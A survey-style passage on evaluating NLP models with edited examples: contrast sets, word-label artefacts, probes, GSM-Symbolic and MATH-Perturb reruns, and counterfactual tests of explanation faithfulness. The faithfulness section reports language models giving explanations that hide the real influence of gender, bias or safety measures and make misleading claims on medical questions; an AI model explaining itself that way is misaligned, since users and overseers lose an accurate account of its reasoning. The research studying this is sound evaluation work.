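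The 91.2% also suggests that edited reviews are easier to classify than ordinary ones once a model has seen the editors' style. The edits have artefacts of their own, which BERT used to tell edited reviews from originals. Even the SVM, using only word counts, could recognise edited reviews 67.4% of the time. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model trained on both sets might detect which kind of review it had and apply a different rule to each. It could then keep using "horror" as a cue in original reviews and treat it as a cue for the opposite label in edited ones. The risk is smaller in NLI, where the classifiers found only weak traces of editing.

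The classifiers trained on reviews without the edited spans give a rough measure of how much signal the rest of the text carries. The SVM beat guessing by 30 points when trained on the full text, and it kept about a quarter of that advantage without the edited spans. Two other simple models kept a little over a third of theirs. BERT kept none, but its training reviews had gaps and its test reviews did not, which may have hurt it more than it hurt models that only count words. The result therefore doesn't prove that BERT doesn't use the remaining text.

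### Testing whether any single word predicts the label

The significance test that Gardner and colleagues ran on SNLI in *Competency Problems* looks for such cues. Its null hypothesis is that no single word carries information about the label, so with three equally common labels, each accompanies a given word a third of the time. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a particular label, the test statistic is

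*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √( *p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n* ),

where *p₀* is the share expected under the null hypothesis.

"Competency Problems" tested about 28,000 words from SNLI and divided the significance level of 0.01 by that number, giving a threshold *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact if it has the same label in at least about 57% of cases, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times 36% is enough. Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they leaned towards a label. That method finds "nobody" but misses common words that lean only slightly, such as "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

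To check whether models pick up these weak associations between words and labels, the group gave them inputs containing a single word, with the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was trained on SNLI and gave entailment 14.7 percentage points more probability on the high-*z* words than on the low-*z* words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, trained on an NLI dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The group acknowledges that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the word in a sentence.

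The parser usually attached a preposition to the same word in both versions of a sentence. By the same test, many of the verb-preposition pairs in that contrast set lean significantly, or almost significantly, towards one attachment in the parser's training data. A learned preference for each pair could therefore explain many of the parser's errors.

### When minimal edits remove a correlation

The same paper asks what editing does to a skewed word. Consider the edited texts that contain the word. Let *s* be the share of them in which the editor changed the label, and *e* the share in which the editor added the word. If the seeds came from the biased annotator described earlier, who rejects a share *r* of the examples that pair the word with label 0, then the probability of label 1 given the word in the edited texts is

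[1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*).

This equals one half in only three cases: the seeds were unbiased (*r* = 0), the editor added the word everywhere it now occurs (*e* = 1), or the label changed half the time (*s* = ½). Gardner and colleagues consider only the last case practical. They recommend that editors flip about half of the labels, and that the decision to flip not depend on which words they change.

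Two of the 2020 contrast sets fit this advice. In the edited BoolQ questions, the median *s* across words was 0.43, and almost no word was still significantly associated with an answer. In the edited IMDb reviews, *s* was 1 for every word, and the words were about as strongly associated with the labels as before. With 339 BoolQ edits, the test can detect only strong associations, so the BoolQ result is weaker than it looks.

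The formula describes only the edited texts, but a CAD training set also contains the seeds. This explains why flipping every label neutralised the genre words in the film reviews, despite the recommendation. If *r* = 0.5, the word has label 1 in 67% of the seeds. If editors leave the word in place and always flip the label, it has label 1 in 33% of the edits and 50% of the combined set. If they flip half the labels, the figures are 50% and 58%. For a training set with one edit per seed, always flipping is therefore better at neutralising the words that editors leave alone.

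Neither rule neutralises the words that editors insert. An editor adds "great" because the new label is positive, but the formula assumes that word changes and label changes are independent. Gardner and colleagues say that human editing cannot realistically satisfy this assumption, and they offer the result as a guideline.

### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein objects to putting all correlations between words and labels in one category. He constructs a toy grammar in which reviewers may like pizza and dislike sushi. If α measures the strength of that preference, then

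P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2,

or 70% when α is 0.4. Balancing the foods, so that α = 0, removes this correlation. But it leaves the one between "delicious" and praise. If 90% of both kinds of comment are phrased without negation, 90% of the comments with "delicious" are positive.

For every word in the toy grammar to be uninformative, α must be exactly zero and reviewers must use negation in exactly half of all comments. A larger grammar would need more such coincidences. Real datasets will therefore almost always violate the null hypothesis, even without annotator bias. Eisenstein thinks Gardner and colleagues are too narrow in attributing these violations to bias.

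Eisenstein also expects some violations to do more harm than others. A model that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "delicious", because preferences for pizza can easily change from one group of reviewers to another, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable. He recommends focusing on words that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label.

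Negation in NLI fits neither account well, because the correct label often depends on "not", even though the word's strong correlation with contradiction is an artefact. Joshi and colleagues think such features are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. As with "sleeping", the remedy is to edit the premise and leave the word in place.

The two papers disagree partly because they have different aims for a dataset. Gardner and colleagues want a test that a model can't pass by recognising "amazing", so even a legitimate opinion word is a problem for them. Eisenstein wants to know which correlations will stop working on other data. The *z*-test can supply a list of candidate words to edit, but only his distinction picks out the spurious ones.

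### Other reasons for failing an edit

A model can also fail on an edited text because the new label is wrong, the text is harder, or the style is unfamiliar. Human scores help test the first two explanations, and on the IMDb contrast set they were high enough that neither could account for many of the failures.

These two causes may explain more in NLI. BERT scored 66.3% on new premises after training on 3,300 pairs of the same kind, but 72.2% on original pairs after training on only half as many originals. So new premises were harder for it even after it had trained on similar ones. Part of the reason must be that the model can no longer infer the label from the hypothesis alone, which the edits were meant to prevent. Debatable labels, such as the one for the man on the river bank with only a camera, would also lower the score.

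To test for unfamiliarity, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained models further on a small number of examples from the difficult test set. Some test sets stopped being difficult after this slight exposure, while others stayed hard. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) sets out how to read the possible outcomes:

- If the gap narrows and the model keeps its accuracy on the original test, the original training data probably lacked such cases.
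- If nothing changes, the model itself may be unable to handle them.
- If accuracy on the original test falls, the model has probably overfitted to the new examples.

In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, researchers trained a RoBERTa model on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples. They had hoped it would learn to handle both original and altered examples, but the change in inputs hurt its performance. They suspect the model exploited artefacts in each dataset that didn't hold in the other.

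BERT's results on NLI look more like the effect of missing training data. Adding 6,600 edited pairs to 1,670 originals raised its accuracy on new premises from 39.7% to 64.6%, and on originals from 72.2% to 73.5%. But about four edits for every original is far more than a slight exposure, so BERT could easily have learned the editors' habits along with the task. The scores don't show how much each contributed to the gains.

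### Other ways to pass an edit

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. If a model gets even one correctly labelled edit wrong, it doesn't handle all texts of that kind. Correct answers can't prove that it does, however many there are, because editors can't write every variant of an original example. A model that passes all of 150 randomly chosen edits could still fail on about 2% of edits of that kind, and the result doesn't cover kinds of edit that nobody tried.

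A model can also succeed on edited examples by using another shortcut. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that ignores word order, scored 91.2% on edited reviews after training on original and edited reviews together. BERT scored 88.3% on the same edited reviews after training on 19,000 originals. Naive Bayes scored higher even though it can't distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, just not long". Most of the edits changed common opinion words, and Naive Bayes had learned from its training data which words such edits tend to use.

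Partial-input baselines can also miss shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made three copies of every SNLI pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance on this dataset because every hypothesis occurs with all three labels, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading the answer off the premise. Premise edits also pair each hypothesis with different labels, but this doesn't guarantee that a successful model compares the two sentences.

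They also found a real case in SNLI, where a BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The extra word cut the error rate by 15%. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the last noun of its premise was "camera". That word alone doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but SNLI has many captions about children smiling at cameras, and workers often contradicted those captions by writing that the child was crying. If an editor changes the last noun of a premise, a model with this shortcut may change its answer and may happen to be right.

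To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and keep the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to models that judge where an AI agent made its mistake. The researchers move one cue within the record of the agent's actions and leave the mistake where it was, so that any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. They also measure accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it.

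### Measuring the size of an effect

Consistency depends only on whether each label is right. The toy classifier in the first section labelled all three reviews correctly once its genre weights were small, although "horror" still lowered every score. The difference between a model's outputs on two versions of a text reveals effects like this, which are too small to change a label.

*CEBaB* was designed for this kind of measurement. Its team expanded 2,299 restaurant reviews into 15,089 texts, and five workers gave each text a rating from one to five stars. If *f* is the model's output, *x* the original and *x*′ the version with one aspect changed, then

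effect on one review = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

average effect = the mean of these differences over all pairs with the same change.

Subtracting the workers' ratings in the same way shows how large the effect should be. In the team's example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and the version with terrible lobster gets two. If a model's expected rating fell from 3.9 to 3.3, the change would be in the right direction but only 0.6 stars instead of two.

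The team used these measured effects to evaluate methods meant to explain how much a concept, such as food quality, matters to a model. An explanation's error is the distance between the effect it predicts and the edit's actual effect. Most of the methods couldn't beat a simple baseline that, instead of editing the review, compares it with a different real review that has the desired aspect labels.

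*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) evaluates probes on CEBaB and three other sets of edits. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and outputs a score for a concept, such as praise for the service. Researchers usually evaluate one by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Let *T* be 1 when a review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be the same for the food. The scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N* both rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only *T* + 0.5*N* changes when an edit adds or removes praise for the food.

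Klein trained probes on samples in which the concept and an unrelated attribute, the nuisance, agreed in 90% of texts. He then applied edits intended to change only the nuisance and calculated

nuisance sensitivity = (mean change in score after the edit) / (difference between the mean scores of the two classes).

A value of 1 means the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would. The table shows the range among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

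| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for service | Praise for food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Among equally good probes of occupation, changing a person's gender moved the score more than four times as far for some as for others. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Most of the sensitivity came from the probes' training samples. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, yet probes relied on it when it was correlated with the label in their training sample. With balanced samples, the average shift mostly disappeared.

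However, an average can hide effects that cancel out. Among Qwen probes trained on balanced restaurant reviews, food edits moved the service score by a median of 0.07 when Klein let increases and decreases offset each other, and by 0.25 when Klein counted only the size of each change.

Edits to the service didn't distinguish good probes from bad ones. Every probe close to the best AUROC responded strongly to them, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the difference between classes, while sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A score can respond fully to the right feature and still respond to a wrong one, and only a label-preserving edit reveals the response to the wrong feature.

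The exact effect sizes are uncertain. Two language models filtered the edits and accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits, and the effects on CEBaB were larger without the filter. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits to be faulty. The ranking of the probes stayed much the same under every filter, so the finding that they differ is more reliable than any single effect size. Klein tested linear probes on only two fairly small models, and his results concern what affects a probe's score, not how the language model uses the information.

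### From an observed pattern to a conclusion

The conclusions below assume that readers have confirmed the labels and found the edited texts no harder than the originals.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A partial-input baseline beats guessing | That part of the input contains a cue to the label | Whether models with the full input use the cue |
| A partial-input baseline does no better than guessing | This baseline found no usable cue in that part | Cues that combine both parts, or that a stronger model could find |
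| A word has a high *z* | The word and the label are associated in this dataset | Whether the association is spurious |
| The model is right on the seed and wrong on a label-changing edit | Its rule is wrong for texts like this one | Which feature misled it, and whether the style was unfamiliar |
| The model is right on every label-changing edit | The test found no fault with these kinds of edit | Other kinds of edit, and other shortcuts |
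| A label-preserving edit moves the output, and placebo edits of similar size don't | The output depends on the edited feature | How often this changes the predicted label |
| Label-preserving edits have an average effect near zero | The feature doesn't push outputs consistently in one direction | Effects on single texts that cancel out |
| A little training on edits closes the gap, and accuracy on originals holds | The model can learn to handle these edits | Whether it learned the task or the editors' style |

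## Testing large language models with edited questions

In most tests so far, researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset and then edited examples from its test set. A large language model such as GPT-4o can do a task without fine-tuning, so the researcher puts the question in a prompt, sometimes after a few worked examples, and takes the answer from the model's reply. An edited question can still expose a shortcut, but the result is harder to interpret.

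With large language models, editors no longer know which artefacts to target. Counting words in SNLI showed that "sleeping" predicts contradiction, but it is hard to do the same for training data that covers much of the web. That data may also contain the test question and its answer. The model could then answer the original question from memory, and almost any edit would lower its score by removing that advantage.

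Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which gives the same text the same label every time, a language model can answer the same question differently because it usually picks its words partly at random. Its accuracy can also change with the format of the prompt. *SCORE* (2025) uses a consistency rate, the share of all pairs of answers to one question that agree. If a model gives one answer seven times and another answer three times, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate is 53%. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 100%.

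Many models also write out reasoning steps before they answer. Researchers can often see in these steps where a solution went wrong, but the steps may not be what determined the answer.

### An adapted procedure

These differences call for some changes to the procedure for contrast sets.

1. Write new edits and don't publish them before the test. Models may have trained on the contrast sets from 2020.
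2. Reword each seed example without changing its meaning or its answer, altering about as many words as the edit does.
3. Put every version in the same prompt, with the same worked examples and settings.
4. Sample several answers to each version, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
5. For each seed, subtract the share of correct answers to the rewording from the share of correct answers to the edit. Average these differences and compute an interval.

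The rewording controls for novelty. If a model does badly on any text it hasn't seen before, it will do badly on both versions, and the difference between them will be small.

For *n* seeds with differences *d*₁ to *dₙ*, the 95% interval is

mean(*d*) ± 1.96 × SD(*d*) / √*n*.

Suppose a model answers the rewording and the edit of each of 100 seeds once, and gets 85 rewordings and 78 edits right. If 12 seeds are right only in the rewording and 5 only in the edit, the difference is −7 points, with an interval from −15 to +1. The standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 5.5 if we ignored the pairing. With 400 seeds and the same proportions, the interval would run from −11 to −3. Sampling more answers per question makes each seed's difference more precise, but only more seeds average out the variation between questions.

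*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of three texts to study models' internal representations. A model succeeded when its representations of an original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of a third text with similar words but a different meaning. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 still failed often in their upper layers when the third text closely matched the original description but changed its objects, attributes or relations. Shared wording therefore affects how these models represent a text, but the study didn't test whether it also changes their answers to edited questions.

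A limited search found no contrast-set scores on NLI or reading comprehension for prompted 2026 models. The closest current result is the gap, described earlier, between GPT-5.4's accuracy and its consistency on reformulated questions. Most recent evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can often compute the correct answer to an edited question.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

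In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular dataset of grade-school word problems. They turned each question into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions from each template. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

Other variants add clauses that require more calculation, or one clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. New numbers usually change the correct answer but keep the solution method. New names and irrelevant clauses are label-preserving edits.

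| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had trained on the original questions. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

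In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that 100 original questions give an imprecise baseline. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% on those questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the new versions. They found a statistically significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models, one of which had improved. They had no results for individual questions, so their test treated the two sets of questions as unrelated and could easily miss a real difference. When they tested seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

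Two of the four significant results are doubtful for another reason. The original results table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, although the scores within each pair differ by 17 and 13 points, respectively, on the original questions. This may be a copying error.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new numbers can make a problem harder. In one question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, which the model has to find. The template allows totals only from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original question. They estimated from Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on plain addition that the model would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller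 ones. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate is for a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that arithmetic errors explain much of the drop in scores. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a typical solution has four equations, this difference would lower the model's score by a little over 2 points, but the score fell by 7.9.

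Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and kept the results for each question. They fitted a model of the form

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ + *uₜ*,

where *variant* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *uₜ* allows for the difficulty of template *t*. The term γ measures the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the original toy question it is 5.1. With 50 blocks, 60 animals, 70 rings and 300 toys in total, it would be 7.8.

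Without γ, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference between original and new versions. Adding γ removed the significance for four of those eight. The prompt mattered too, since five of the eight showed no significant difference with any of four other prompt formats. With some of those formats, Llama 3 8B often returned no answer, and counting only correct answers would make this look like poor mathematics.

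A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is unaffected, especially with only 100 seeds. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that new names and numbers lower every model's score. The tests also provide little evidence about current models, because all 20 models tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters and came from the 2024 list.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, anyone who understands a grade-school problem should solve every version of it. They therefore take the problems whose original version a model solved and look at the share of new versions it also solves, which should be 100% if the model understands the problems. This measure is similar to contrast consistency, but a lower share doesn't prove memorisation, because a model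 that makes random slips on 10% of all questions will fail 10% of the new versions whether or not it memorised the originals.

### Irrelevant details

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions dropped significantly for every model. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause didn't help most of them.

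The newest rerun found is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post that tests GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, accuracy dropped by close to the original amount. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, the three models' accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

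In one rejected clause, a later review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers, so a careful reader might well adjust the total. One accepted clause describes a bulk discount that doesn't apply to the quantity in the question. The post concludes that the original drop came largely from models reasonably treating an ambiguous detail as relevant.

This is good evidence that faulty edits can produce a large drop and that these models can ignore many irrelevant details, but it is weaker evidence that the problem has disappeared. With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is at least 4 points, so the result rules out a 30-point drop but not a small one. The filter may also have removed some fair questions, because GPT-5.5 may classify a clause as ambiguous when that clause would mislead it. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering,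 it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. The drops were again indistinguishable from zero, but a language model had still selected the questions.

The original study also tested GPT-4o, so progress in newer models can't explain its small drop on the filtered questions. The filter removed either faulty questions or the hard ones.

The post describes these questions as too easy to distinguish between current models, but the post covers only English. *MGSM-Pro* applies the method to nine languages, with five versions of each question. When the digits changed, accuracy fell sharply in many languages with little training data.

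### Edits that break the solution method

A model can pass the tests with new numbers by repeating familiar steps. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares edits that keep the solution method with edits that make it fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote one edit of each kind for 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition problems. They kept the wording close to the original and made sure that both edits had new answers. A second annotator checked each answer. The models could not use a calculator or run code.

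One original problem seats ten people at a round table and picks three at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The edited problem gives the presenters an order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. If the three sit together, the second presenter has a 1/3 chance of being in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. In one published solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the edited problem in 10 of 20 repeated trials, so a single trial would not have shown how reliably it could do so.

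| Model | Original | Method kept | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini. These figures compare scores on problems edited so that the original solution method still works with scores on problems edited so that it no longer does. Compared with scores on the original problems, the drops on the second set are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

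These scores are out of date. The notes to the leaderboard kept by Huang and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, and a limited search found no scores for models from 2026. Current models have almost solved the original kind of problem. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for another selection of MATH problems, puts Gemini 3 Pro first at 96.4%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because scores have saturated. This result doesn't show whether the gap on method-breaking edits has closed.

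### Memorised answers, shortcuts and harder problems

A drop on edited questions has at least three possible explanations, and each needs its own comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the original answer | Method-keeping edits of published problems and of new, unpublished ones | Scores fall only for the published problems, and some wrong answers repeat the old answer |
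| The model applies a familiar method without checking that it fits | A method-breaking edit and an unrelated new problem that people find equally hard | The model does worse on the edit, and its solution follows the old method |
| The edit is a harder problem | The same questions given to people, or to the model with a calculator | People also do worse, or the calculator removes the drop |

For memorisation, we can subtract one drop from the other:

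extra drop = (original − edited, published problems) − (original − edited, new problems).

MATH-Perturb allows a rough version of this, because 164 of its problems come from the part of MATH released for training and 115 from the test part. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 7.3% of the edited versions that keep the same solution method. On problems from the test part, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The two changes differ by 27.6 points, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the edits. The same difference is 7.1 points for GPT-4o and 3.2 for o1-mini, but with so few problems, chance could account for either. The test part is also public, so the comparison understates memorisation if a model trained on both parts.

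Exact recall explains few of the failures on method-breaking edits. For most models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. The share was higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash, its thinking version and o1-mini. Even when the answers matched, the models almost never copied the text of their earlier solutions, and more often ignored the new condition.

That suggests a shortcut in the reasoning. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to what they call memorisation, which includes using an old technique where it no longer applies. With samples this small, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

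They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This fixed 24% to 40% of the larger commercial models' errors on method-breaking edits but also made those models fail many problems they had solved without it, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. The new failures are the best evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model, because the question was the same in both conditions.

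Difficulty must also explain part of the drop. The annotators deliberately wrote edits that break the original method and require harder techniques, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues found more calculation errors and gaps in mathematical knowledge among the weaker models. Without human scores, or model scores on unrelated problems of equal difficulty, we can't say how much of o1-mini's 15.8-point drop comes from each cause.

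The rerun of GSM-Symbolic includes a better comparison for arithmetic, in which Długosz and colleagues asked models to write a short program and then ran it to get the answer. For Phi-2, the difference between original and new versions disappeared, and so did the effect of large numbers. Phi-2 could apparently set up the problem but made mistakes in the calculation.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

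A model's written explanation implies that some parts of the question influenced its answer and that others did not. Researchers can test this by changing one part and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B), each with two good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and character traits in 85% of the trials, age in 62% and gender in none. The researchers then swapped only the genders. If gender had not affected its choice, the model would still have usually chosen B, now a man. Instead, it chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

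To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues measure two things for every concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages or genders. One is how far the answers move when an edit changes the concept. The other is how often the explanations cite it. If *P* is the distribution of answers to the original question and *P*′ the distribution after the edit,

causal effect = average over edits of Σ *P*′(answer) × ln( *P*′(answer) / *P*(answer) )

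implied effect = average share of explanations that cite the concept, over the original and edited questions

faithfulness = correlation between the two across the concepts in the question.

For gender in the nursing example, the causal effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, and the implied effect is 0. The implied effects of age and traits are about 0.67 and 0.84. Suppose further edits showed that the causal effects of age and traits were 0.02 and 0.05 (invented figures). The correlation between causal and implied effects would then be −0.97, because the explanations would mention the two concepts with little effect and omit the one with a large effect.

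To do this for a whole dataset, the researchers have another language model list the concepts in each question, propose alternative values and write the edits. Some edits replace a concept's value and others remove the concept. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation and most questions contain few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that shares information between questions, based on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

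Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found that some of the models' explanations hid the influence of bias and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

The score ignores direction, so an explanation gets credit for citing age even if age pushed the answer the other way. A real reason can also have no measurable effect when another reason is enough on its own. If an applicant has two qualifications and either would get her the job, removing one changes nothing. The score also depends on edits that change only one concept, and another language model may not make such edits reliably.

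Researchers can also ask the model to explain itself by writing the edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) has a model reverse a paragraph's sentiment with as few changes as possible, to check whether the model's explanation is consistent with its behaviour. This test is similar to the one in which o3 often failed to flip its own prediction with a small edit.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts for such edits on film reviews and SNLI pairs, using Llama and Qwen models. Keeping the model's original answer in the conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings. Guiding the edit with a rationale generally brought the changes closer to the evidence that people had marked, and raised the agreement score from 0.439 to 0.584 for the largest Llama model on film reviews. But these more human-like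 edits were not always the most faithful, so a reader can't judge an explanation by how sensible the edit looks. Testing it requires giving the edited text to the model in a new conversation and checking whether its answer changes.

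## Whether training on edited examples improves out-of-distribution accuracy

Kaushik and colleagues collected their edits mainly as training data. They hoped that a classifier trained on both versions of each text would stop relying on spurious features and so do better on out-of-distribution text, which comes from a different source or domain than the training data. Product reviews, for example, are out of distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews.

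### What to compare with

Adding edits to a training set changes two things at once. The model sees counterfactual pairs, and it also sees more examples, which usually help whatever they contain. Three training sets are needed to separate these effects:

- the seed examples alone
- the seed examples and their edits
- a size-matched control, which has as many ordinary examples as the second set has in total.

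The gain over the seeds then has two parts:

gain from adding edits = (control − seeds) + (seeds and edits − control).

Only the gain beyond what the same number of ordinary examples would have achieved is evidence for editing. BERT's scores in the 2019 experiments show how much it matters to control for the number of examples. The experiments used 1,700 seed reviews with 1,700 edits, and about 1,700 seed NLI pairs with 6,600 edits.

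| BERT tested on | Seeds alone | Seeds and edits | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IMDb reviews | 87.4 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 82.2 | 95.1 | 86.1 |
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 72.2 | 73.5 | 77.8 |
| Edited SNLI pairs | 49.6 | 67.1 | 55.4 |

Compared with extra unedited examples, shown in the last column, edited examples improve accuracy on edited text but reduce it on ordinary text. Without that comparison, they seem to help on all four tests. On ordinary reviews, adding edited examples raises accuracy by 1.1 points, which is 1.7 points less than the 2.8-point gain from adding unedited reviews. On edited reviews, adding edited examples raises accuracy by 12.9 points, of which 3.9 come from having more data and 9.0 from the edits.

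The NLI results show the same trade-off at a larger scale. BERT scored 67.1% on edited pairs when trained on 8,300 examples that included edits, and 64.3% when trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the model trained on the smaller set scored 16.9 points lower than the other.

None of these four tests is out of distribution. The unedited texts come from the same source as the seeds, and the same group of editors wrote the edited texts and the training edits, so a model can do well on the edited texts by learning the editors' habits. Testing whether training on edited examples improves out-of-distribution accuracy requires unedited text from a source not used in the training set.

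The control examples should also come from the same source as the seeds, because examples from elsewhere change the mixture of topics and styles as well as the number of examples. A small control can give an unusually high or low score by chance, so it's better to draw several and train on each more than once. Huang and colleagues, who tested the NLI edits out of distribution, drew five controls of 8,300 pairs and did 20 training runs at a time with randomly chosen settings.

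Datasets of the same size can cost very different amounts to collect. IMDb reviews come with ratings that serve as labels, so another 1,700 of them cost almost nothing, while 1,700 edits take crowd workers about 140 hours. A developer with a fixed budget would want to compare the edits with whatever else the money could buy.

### Sentiment

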